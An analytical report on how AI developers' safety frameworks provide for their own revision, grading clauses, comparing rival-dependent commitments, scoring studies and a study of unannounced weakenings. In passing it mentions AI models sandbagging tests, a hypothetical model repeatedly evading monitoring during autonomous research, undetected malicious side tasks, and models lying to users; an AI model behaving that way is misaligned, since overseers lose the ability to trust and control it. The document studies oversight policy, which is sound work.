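OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It watches for better ways of drawing out those abilities and reassesses its tests "as needed", which is a grade 3. It also checks its automated tests with more expensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts. If several deep dives found dangerous abilities in models that the automated tests had cleared, OpenAI would have excellent grounds to replace those tests, but the framework doesn't specify how many such disagreements OpenAI would tolerate.

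### Safeguards

When OpenAI chooses a safeguard, it also chooses a way to measure the safeguard's effectiveness and a minimum level it must meet. Falling below that minimum would be a very precise trigger, but the general clause on failing safeguards relies instead on "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected. This grade 3 clause commits OpenAI only to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient.

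Anthropic says the details of its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons may change, but that the protections will remain at least as robust over time. It doesn't identify any finding that would warrant a change.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments and may change, but that it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it couldn't meet them. Anthropic thus names a bad reason for revision in advance, which is rare in clauses of this kind. The clause would be more useful if it also covered the thresholds and if the goals were binding.

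OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a different sort of clause, which covers standards that OpenAI hasn't yet written. The framework has two capability thresholds for each tracked risk, High and Critical, but gives safeguard standards only for High. If a model reaches Critical, the guideline is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. This clause is a grade 5 because it pairs a named observation with a pause and an addition to the company's standards. The addition would fill a gap rather than correct an error, since a model reaching Critical doesn't show that OpenAI put the threshold in the wrong place.

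In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had become the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. The announcement has a section on the safeguards such abilities require, but OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. Astra therefore reached Critical before the update was finished, and version 2 of the framework doesn't specify what should happen in that case.

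### Looking back at past judgements

A company can also find errors by comparing its past conclusions with what happened later. Anthropic requires some of this in its Risk Reports. Each report must describe notable cases where the company's safeguards changed or departed from what the previous report described, and how that affected overall risk. It must also list changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals, and discuss whether certain decisions to use a model internally between reports look reasonable in light of new information.

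The last of these duties is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to a regular search for evidence that would revise it. Suppose the company decided in May to let a new model do research autonomously because it believed the model couldn't evade monitoring, and in July an engineer found that the model had evaded it repeatedly. The next Risk Report would have to discuss the decision, and readers could see that the basis for it was wrong. But the duty applies only to models that the report wouldn't otherwise review, and Anthropic doesn't have to ask whether the same mistake affects its thresholds. The list of duties also doesn't include checking whether the risk estimates in earlier reports were accurate.

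OpenAI's governance framework adopts the EU code's requirement to state the conditions under which the case for each model would no longer hold, but it gives no sample conditions. It does give examples of events that could lead OpenAI to update its report on a model sold in the EU: further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new uses that increase the risk, or a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether reports on its most capable models need an update. It won't consider one necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception is understandable because it saves work, but the older model may well stay in use.

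Google DeepMind may update a model's safety case after monitoring reveals incidents or other problems. A material update goes back to the body that approved the original case. As with the other two companies, this is mainly a way to correct the judgement about one model.

### What rivals do

The companies are more willing to name an observation when it concerns somebody else. All three describe circumstances in which other developers' behaviour would change what they require of themselves. Most of these clauses change the requirement without changing the text, so they are not strictly revision clauses, but the six-step scale can still measure how specific they are.

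Anthropic starts from a low default. It recommends strong safety standards for the industry but will not commit to following them alone, on the reasoning that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. It then makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
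- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

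Each observation would make Anthropic stricter. But neither of the first two commitments applies if just one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, because Anthropic then isn't safely in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful. That situation seems at least as likely as either of the cases they cover. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparison with other companies' risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

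OpenAI starts from a stricter default but could lower its requirements for a risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and provide information to prove that they are.

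The last condition stops two companies that both follow it from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. If one relaxes its safeguards to a level just above the other's, the other can't then use the clause to go lower, because it would have to stay above the first. The condition gives much less protection against a developer with no such rule and minimal safeguards, since almost anything would be more protective than that.

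OpenAI also has a less conspicuous way to take rivals into account. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other things. The three conditions don't appear in that part of the text. The group could conclude that modest safeguards are enough because similar models are already available, and might not see this as an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

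Google DeepMind is the most permissive of the three. It may change the security it recommends for a threshold if, for example, a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, or if the company judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. When it decides whether to release a model that could be misused, it can count the weak safeguards on other public models as a reason to think that its own model adds little risk. It can accept security that only matches what other developers apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI's would have to be better. It doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on any of this.

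All these clauses rest on the sensible argument that a safeguard against something anyone can already get elsewhere has drawbacks for users and may prevent very little harm. But each company can make that argument by pointing at the others. The companies also place the burden of proof differently. Anthropic's two main commitments make it stricter only if there is clear or strong evidence, whereas OpenAI becomes more lenient only after rigorous confirmation. If the facts about rivals are unclear, as they often will be, Anthropic stays at its looser default and OpenAI at its stricter one.

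### The grades together

The table lists the main clauses. "Direction" means a clause's likely effect on the company's own requirements. The last five rows are the clauses about rivals.

| Company | Part covered, and when it may change | Grade | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole policy, as the company learns more | 1 | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Whole framework, yearly or if its adequacy is in doubt | 3 | Not stated |
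| OpenAI | Whole governance framework, yearly and on listed factors | 3 | Not stated |
| OpenAI | List of tracked risks, on significant new information | 3 | Either |
| OpenAI | List of tracked risks, if a model can survive and copy itself harmfully | 4 | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds and test frequency, if progress outruns the buffer | 3 | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds, after a false alarm | 4 | Looser |
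| OpenAI | Tests, if better ways to draw out abilities appear | 3 | Stricter |
| OpenAI | Tests, if a model sandbags | 4 | Stricter |
| Anthropic | Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | 1 | Same or stricter |
| Anthropic | Roadmap goals, as understanding improves | 1 | Either |
| OpenAI | Safeguards, if they seem not to work | 3 | Stricter |
| OpenAI | Missing safeguards for Critical models, when a model gets there | 5 | Stricter |
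| Anthropic | Duty to contain risk, if far ahead of rivals | 5 | Stricter |
| Anthropic | Duty to contain risk, if all close rivals do so | 5 | Stricter |
| Anthropic | Safeguards, if a rival has a better one | 4 | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels, if similar public models have less security | 4 | Looser |
| OpenAI | Safeguards, if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | 4 | Looser |

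Another reader could split these clauses differently or score a few of them higher or lower, but the broad pattern would probably stay the same. For example, a reader who thought that a "potential response" commits OpenAI to too little would lower its sandbagging clause to a 3.

Only three of the nine clauses graded 4 or 5 would loosen a company's requirements. Both of the observations that Google DeepMind names would loosen its requirements. Anthropic's three clauses would all make its requirements stricter, but they start from a default that the company lowered in February 2026, when it stopped promising to contain the risk from its models whatever its competitors did. The first two would restore part of that promise if their conditions were met.

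Of the nine named observations, two concern tests or alert thresholds, one concerns the list of risks, and six concern safeguards or the duty to contain risk, which are important parts of the frameworks. But five of those six depend on what rivals do, and the sixth fills a gap OpenAI left in its framework. No company names an observation that would show one of its existing safeguards to be inadequate or lead it to change a capability threshold.

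Part of the reason may be that the evidence is hard to get. OpenAI notes that some of these risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, so experience can't show directly whether a threshold is too high or too low. But other companies' models provide some experience. If a model above a threshold has been public for a year with weak safeguards, how much harm people have done with it is evidence about the threshold. Google DeepMind already considers how often misuse has occurred and how severe it was when deciding how strong a model's safeguards need to be, but it doesn't commit to using that record to check the threshold.

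## What the other nine frameworks say, and how scoring studies rate all twelve

Of the other nine developers, Magic, which builds coding models, comes closest to naming evidence about where a threshold should be. It wrote in July 2024 that it might raise its threshold if public evidence emerged that models above that threshold could spread freely without a significant risk of catastrophe. Most of the others commit to revising their frameworks on general grounds, and three say little more than that the text will change.

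### Who has a framework

METR's list of twelve developers still seems right. Zhu, whose collection of framework versions runs to July 2026, arrived at the same twelve. METR adds in a footnote that IBM and Samsung published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments, but leaves them out of its comparison.

Neither list includes the French company Mistral or any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Zhipu. Some of these companies may have unpublished frameworks, since even the EU code doesn't always require publication.

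These gaps affect the twelve developers that do have frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can loosen some of their safeguards when another company has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A capable developer with no framework is an obvious source of such a model.

### The nine revision clauses

Four of the nine developers replaced their frameworks in 2026, after METR's comparison. The current versions are Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026, not to be confused with OpenAI's compliance document of the same name), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) and Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). Zhu found only one labelled version of each of the other five, which are Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and the frameworks of NVIDIA, Cohere, G42 and Magic, whose revision clauses METR quotes.

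The grade in the table is for the most specific clause about changing the framework itself.

| Developer | Version | Review interval | Stated grounds | Named observation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | 12 months | Reason to doubt the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence | None | 3 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 12 months | Advances in the science of testing and safeguards | None | 3 |
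| Amazon | February 2025 | 12 months | Significant technological developments | None | 3 |
| xAI | June 2026 | "Periodically" | Experience, and insight into future models | None | 1 |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | "Regularly" | New findings, emerging threats, industry advances | None | 1 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | None | The company's own new practices | None | 1 |
| G42 | February 2025 | 12 months, by an outside reviewer | Evolving standards, more capable models | A model reaches a capability threshold | 5 |
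| Naver | Version 2.0, July 2026 | None | Newly identified risks | None | 3, for its list of risks |
| Magic | July 2024 | None | Public evidence that more capable models are safe to spread | None | 3, for its threshold |

G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, has the clause with the highest grade, a 5. If a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, "G42 will update this Framework to define a more advanced threshold", with stronger safeguards. But a model that reaches a threshold is classification evidence, and the clause adds a higher threshold without requiring G42 to reconsider the existing one. OpenAI's clause on models that reach Critical has the same limitation.

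G42 also promises a yearly outside review of whether its framework is adequate, whereas Anthropic's reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures. But the METR extract describes G42's review as a comparison with industry standards, so it would probably miss a mistake that the whole industry shares.

Magic's clause has a lower grade but is more relevant to what evidence would change the framework. Its main trigger is a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of coding ability. In this report's terms, that is closer to an alert threshold, since the score is a proxy for abilities such as cyberattack and automated AI research. Magic says "we may update this threshold upward over time" if evidence emerges that more proficient models are safe to spread. The board would have to approve the change, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety.

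This is the only clause in the twelve frameworks that describes a kind of evidence for moving this sort of threshold because danger turned out to begin at a different level. Magic doesn't say how much evidence would be enough, or over what period. The clause also covers only raising the threshold, so if models scoring 40% turned out to be dangerous, Magic would have no stated reason to lower it. Within three weeks of publishing the policy, according to Zhu, Magic replaced the comparison scores that motivated the 50% threshold with those of newer models, but it seems to have left the threshold unchanged, which is a small sign that the number depends only loosely on its justification.

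Cohere's revision clause is probably the weakest of the nine. The company, which sells AI to businesses, wrote that its framework "will be updated as we continue to develop new best practices". The other vague clauses at least refer to something outside the company, such as emerging threats. Cohere's wording ties updates only to its own practices, so it could learn of a new risk without having to revise the framework.

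#### Clauses on general grounds

Meta refused to sign the EU code, but its revision clause follows the code almost word for word. Meta will update its framework at least every twelve months, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has been materially undermined. Google DeepMind borrowed the same grounds but says only that it "may" change its thresholds after a review. Meta's commitment is firmer, but Meta doesn't say which part of its framework it would change.

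Meta also has four criteria for which catastrophic outcomes to track, and they closely resemble OpenAI's five. It may remove an outcome that stops meeting them. One criterion is that nobody can currently cause the outcome without general-purpose AI. Meta therefore compares against the tools available now, whereas OpenAI compares against those available in 2021. If cheap laboratory equipment let a small group make a known weapon without general-purpose AI, Meta would have grounds to stop tracking that outcome, even if its models made the work easier still.

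More unusually, Meta's framework treats the failure of testing as a risk in its own right. One outcome it tracks is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, for example because test results consistently fail to predict behaviour in use. For most developers, this would be evidence for revising the framework. Under Meta's framework, it can also raise the model's risk rating, and Meta can't release a model rated high until it has validated the model's safeguards. But Meta would presumably have to validate them with tests too, after finding that its tests were unreliable.

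Microsoft promises to hold an "explicit discussion" at least every twelve months about how its framework may need to improve. It accepts that scientific advances may add requirements or remove the need for existing ones.

Microsoft also states one of its key assumptions, that benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering currently give the most useful early warning of dangerous abilities. It screens models with these benchmarks and runs deeper tests only on those that show frontier capabilities. A model with mediocre general scores but exceptional ability in chemistry could miss the deeper tests, and if it turned out to be dangerous, the assumption would be false. Microsoft plans to screen for dangerous abilities more directly as tests mature, but it doesn't say that a missed model would hasten the change. It documents the assumptions behind each deeper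 test and any concerns about validity. Those records would be very useful for the yearly discussion, but the framework doesn't connect the two.

Amazon's clause barely qualifies for a 3. The company will revisit its framework at least annually and update it as needed "in connection with significant technological developments", as METR quotes it, but AI has such developments in most months. Zhu's corpus contains no Amazon version after February 2025, and outsiders can't tell from the document whether Amazon has revisited it and found nothing to change.

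Naver, a South Korean internet company, has the opposite problem, because its framework contains few claims that could be wrong. The 2026 version has no capability thresholds. Naver sorts risks into a grid that crosses three groups that could suffer harm with three things worth protecting, and newly identified risks feed back into the grid. The nine cells are so broad (one is economic harm to members of society) that almost any new risk would fit into an existing one.

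#### Incidents that revise the model's file only

xAI lists four trigger points, which include a serious incident and reason to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has materially changed. They resemble the EU code's grounds for updating a report on a model, and xAI cites the code elsewhere in its text. What they trigger, however, is another look at the model. The framework itself gets a review "periodically", though California law requires a yearly one from the developers it covers.

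xAI says it "may" hold a post-mortem after a critical incident and "may" use it to change its risk management practices. Microsoft's responses to serious incidents include follow-up reviews and policy updates. Neither company says its safety framework would change, so these provisions earn no credit in the table.

### Numerical rules

Most of the numerical rules in these nine frameworks only classify models or schedule tests, though they can make a framework look open to revision by evidence.

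| Rule | Status | What a result is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: dishonesty rate below one in two on the MASK benchmark | Dropped June 2026 | The model (classification) |
| Naver: test early if performance rises sixfold | Dropped July 2026 | The model (classification) |
| Meta: at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test of misaligned agents | Current, as examples | The model (classification) |
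| Meta: below 75% on every category of simple hacking challenge | Current, as an example | The model (classification) |
| Meta: 80% safe answers to dangerous biology questions, 40% under attack | Current, as an example | The model's safeguards (classification) |
| Meta: new benchmarks saturated within six months | Current | The pace of AI progress (classification, but ambiguous) |
| Magic: 50% on LiveCodeBench | Current | The model (classification) |
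| Microsoft: use only benchmarks on which the best models score below 70% | Current | The test |

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version before the current one, set the best known of these limits. xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below one in two, and it planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks. Instead, as Zhu notes, the June 2026 version replaced the number with a general judgement about whether risks are acceptable.

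Under xAI's old rule, a model that was dishonest 55% of the time would have failed, but that result would not have shown whether 50% was a sensible limit. Evidence for revising the rule would have been, for example, a model that scored well on MASK and then routinely misled its users. xAI never said what it would do in that case.

Meta now uses the same benchmark. Its 40% limit applies once a model can complete most software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or can carry out a malicious side task without leaving any sign of it. If the 40% is the share of answers that aren't lies, a model could lie up to 60% of the time and still pass, which is looser than the limit xAI dropped. Meta calls its numbers illustrative and subject to revision "as our evaluation methodologies mature". The limit is precise, but the revision clause is only a grade 1.

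Meta's 75% alert threshold for hacking is clear, and it is more cautious than it looks because Meta counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with a 13% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 75% of the challenges (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Meta provisionally rates a model that reaches the threshold as high risk and won't deploy it until it has gone through more realistic tests. If a model that stayed below 75% later carried out a serious attack, Meta would update its report on the model, but no rule would require it to reconsider the threshold.

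Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) set a goal of testing every three months, and sooner if performance had "increased six times", in the wording that Zhu quotes. If Naver meant scores on tests with a fixed maximum, the rule would almost never have triggered an early test, because a model that already scores 17 out of 100 can't improve sixfold. Google DeepMind's similar figure avoided this problem because it referred to effective compute, which can grow sixfold repeatedly. Naver's 2026 version replaced the rule with criteria based on a service's context, use and impact.

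Meta would consider AI progress to be substantially accelerating if models saturated new benchmarks within six months of their release, across several fields and for at least two recent benchmarks in each. That could happen because AI research had sped up, or because people had started writing easier benchmarks, in which case the measure would be at fault. Meta doesn't explain how it would tell the difference.

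Microsoft's rule, stated in a footnote, is the only one in the table about the quality of a test. A benchmark qualifies for Microsoft's screening only if the best models typically score below 70%, so the company must stop relying on a benchmark once scores rise past that point. This isn't quite revision evidence, because the framework doesn't list the benchmarks and its text can stay the same when they change.

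### How the scoring studies rate the frameworks

The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a percentage score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 developer-criterion pairs.

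The overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
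| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low scores partly reflect a standard drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between 18% and 54% is harder to excuse, because at least one AI company has already written down each of the commitments needed to close it.

On thresholds, every developer scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. This matters for revision because a threshold can only be wrong relative to some aim.

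Suppose a company says it will accept a 0.1% chance per year of a mass-casualty attack made possible by its models. It estimates that 20 groups a year would try, and that each would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of success using a model just below the company's threshold. The total risk is about 20/50,000, or 0.04% a year, which is within the tolerance. Then a trial with volunteers suggests that each group's chance is closer to 1 in 10,000. The risk is now about 0.2% a year, twice the stated tolerance, so the company has to lower the threshold or improve its safeguards. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be much less certain. But without a stated tolerance, the company could see the same trial results and call the new risk acceptable too.

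The results on uncertainty are worse, with most developers scoring near zero for committing to look for risks they hadn't already identified. A framework that tests only for listed dangers will produce plenty of classification evidence about them but very little evidence that the list is incomplete. Some current texts would presumably earn credit here. Microsoft describes open-ended red teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of what to look for), and Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes.

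Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weaker standards. Their argument is about explaining changes after making them. None of the study's four main parts or their subdivisions covers what evidence should cause a change. The closest subdivision covers monitoring and comparing results with preset thresholds, which again takes the thresholds as given.

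METR's comparison assigns no scores. It credits all twelve frameworks with an update policy, but by a low standard. Naver qualified with one sentence about continuous updating in its 2024 text, while Google DeepMind has a full procedure. METR's examples of reasons to update include new capabilities to test for, better evaluations and more concrete commitments. These all add to a framework or refine it, and none involves finding that a threshold was in the wrong place.

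The most recent ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic again received the highest overall grade and led five of the six areas, while OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last. The index covers much more than frameworks, including technical research and current harms, so a company's grade indicates little about its revision clause.

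Anthropic comes first in both sets of ratings, but its clause on revising the policy as a whole is a grade 1, two steps below Amazon's. The raters were measuring other things, so anyone who wants to know whether a framework provides for its own correction has to read the clause.

These scores are still useful for showing what is feasible. If G42 can promise an outside review of its framework's adequacy, larger companies will find it hard to argue that such a review is impractical. But scores go out of date quickly. Six of the twelve developers have issued new versions since Stelling and colleagues first published in December 2025, so some scores probably describe texts no longer in force. The study's stated limitations include that it assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that companies may not do what they have written.

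Scoring a framework at one moment also makes revisions hard to judge, because it rewards a precise number whether or not the number was right. By that standard, xAI's framework got worse when xAI removed its limit on dishonesty, even if xAI did so because it had learned that MASK scores don't predict how a model behaves with real users. xAI published no explanation for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason.

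## How much the frameworks have changed, and how much of it was announced

Most developers publish some account of the changes when they revise a framework, such as a changelog or a blog post. But Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment and found that only about 36% of the material changes were clear from these accounts. Zhu also found that companies weakened existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthened them, but did not record what evidence, if any, prompted each change.

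### How the study works

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers: 31 labelled versions, three Korean copies of Naver's framework, and nine files that developers posted in place of earlier ones without changing the label. Seven developers have published at least two versions, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced 12 of these. Anthropic published redlines for five of the other seven, so every change in those five is already visible. The last two are Anthropic's change from version 2.0 to 2.1 and Google DeepMind's first revision, and Zhu seems to give no reason for leaving them out.

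Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, however weakly. Both "We will test every model" and "we may consult outside experts" would count. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the company had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu recorded commitments with no earlier counterpart as added, and coded 710 commitments in total.

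Under Zhu's rules, a change from "will" to "aim to" is a weakening. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, but dropping one that follows "for example" isn't, because the commitment still holds without the example. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

The next step was to check each material change against the company's own account of the revision. A change is *announced* if a reader of the account alone would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It is *partly announced* if the company pointed to the commitment, or to the type of commitment, without giving the direction or substance of the change. It is *silent* if the company did neither. With A, P and S for the numbers in each group, and M for all material changes (A + P + S), the silent share has two versions:

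- strict silent share = (S + P) / M
- lenient silent share = S / M

Anthropic's revision of its framework from version 2.2 to 3.0, in February 2026, contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced share is 67% (58/86) if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict share) and 31% (27/86) if they do not (the lenient share).

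Anthropic clearly announced that it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally. It also described a new schedule of Risk Reports but didn't mention that this replaced a rule requiring new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, so that change was only partly announced. The unannounced changes include the end of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's account ran to about 14,000 words, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

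### What changed, and what companies announced

The table gives Zhu's counts for the 12 revisions. "Weaker" includes commitments that a company removed or relocated.

| Revision | Weaker | Stronger | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
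| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
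| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

The earlier versions in these pairs contained 536 commitments in total. About 43% did not materially change, another 43% became weaker, and 14% became stronger.

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed, 230 became weaker, or 75% (95% confidence interval 70% to 80%). No single company accounts for this result, since the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer Zhu leaves out. But the latest revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened, as did xAI's small revision of December 2025.

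The 75% also leaves out 173 additions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the weaker share would fall to about 48%. That would be too generous, because a new commitment can be as slight as something the company "may" do. But it would be a mistake to read the 75% as a measure of how much worse the frameworks have become. Meta added 57 commitments and weakened 11, and whether its new framework is stronger overall depends on which ones matter most. (Naver's additions are probably too high, because the 2024 text Zhu used was only a summary.)

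Across the eight revisions with an account, 252 of 392 material changes, or 64% (59% to 69%), were silent on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, 118 were, or 30% (26% to 35%). So companies gave no hint of about three changes in ten, and hinted at another third without saying what had changed.

Companies did not mention 18% of their changes to thresholds and test triggers, the lowest share for any type of commitment, but they described another 42% too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed.

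On the strict reading, companies left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings unannounced. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they were vaguer about weakenings. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve. Its changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which is accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the interval had doubled.

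This difference is less secure than the others. It is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the test treats every change as independent, and the changes come from only eight revisions. In seven of the eight, weakenings were more often unannounced than strengthenings. If both were equally likely to be announced, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Four of the eight revisions contained four strengthenings or fewer, so coding a single change differently could shift their figures a lot.

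xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, and the headline rates exclude it for that reason. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict share to 71% and the lenient share to 43%. Half of those changes date from June 2026, when California's duty to justify material modifications was already in force.

Developers can also change a framework without issuing a new version. Of the nine files they replaced under the same label, eight contained no material change. In the ninth, from March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework's scope to exclude models that merely matched the most capable ones, and changed the condition under which it would withhold a model.

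### How far to trust the figures

Language models did most of the coding. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for a first pass over all 710 rows, then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Claude models also did the later reliability checks. Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. Anthropic's models were also judging Anthropic's own revisions, which is a little awkward, although the study's findings about Anthropic aren't especially favorable.

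Two Claude models that hadn't taken part in the first pass coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about which changes were material and in which direction they went. They did worse on whether a company had announced a change, where the standard measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The models disagreed with Zhu's announcement codes about 24% of the time and would have disagreed about 60% of the time by chance, so alpha is roughly 1 − 0.24/0.60 = 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict share. On this sample, the models' strict shares were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so the disagreement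 doesn't overturn the main result.

The lenient share fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mainly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict share fell only from 67% to 64%. These corrections went against the hypothesis, which is reassuring about Zhu's motives, but the lenient share is not very reliable if rereading the same documents can lower it by 23 points.

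The results also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a company weakens its security rules and writes only that it has "updated" them. That counts as one partly announced change if the coder treated the old rules as one commitment, but as three if the coder split them into three. Zhu repeated the calculation with sections of the documents as the unit, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict share fell to 49% and the lenient share to 20%. These figures are closer to what a casual reader would experience, but the 64% is probably more relevant to somebody who relies on one particular commitment.

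The figures also can't be compared with other industries, because nobody seems to have measured how fully airlines or banks, for example, account for changes to their own safety or risk policies. The figures are useful for comparing AI developers with each other, but they can't show that AI developers are unusually secretive, even though clearly announcing only a third of changes sounds poor.

### Weaker commitments and new evidence

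"Weaker" in Zhu's data means that a commitment binds the company less. It doesn't mean that the change was a mistake.

If Anthropic raised an alert threshold under its 2023 provision for overcautious tests, the change would count as a weakening in Zhu's data, even though the company would be correcting an error as it had promised. A company could also tighten a rule for show, without any evidence, and that would count as a strengthening.

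Stelling and colleagues also suggest that a company may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated, or may have simplified the public document while its internal practice stayed the same or became stricter.

Zhu considers two explanations for why companies might say less about weakenings. The first comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Specialists in a large organisation see only their own part, so the people who write a changelog describe the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. That would cause omissions, but no more for weakenings than for strengthenings. The second is that organisations tend to display formal rules that are detached from what they do, and so advertise new commitments more than retreats from old ones. Zhu thinks this fits the direction of the results better, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to mislead.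 The gap is mostly in how vaguely changes are described, though, so the explanation could be more mundane. A company that loosens twenty requirements under one theme may describe only the theme.

### What outside monitors catch

Anyone can find unannounced changes by comparing the two texts. Zhu found that the changelog for OpenAI's 2025 revision did not mention a footnote under which fine-tuned versions of less capable models would ordinarily need no extra safety measures. But by the day after publication, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had publicly criticised OpenAI for dropping required tests for fine-tuned models, as Fortune (2025) reported. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

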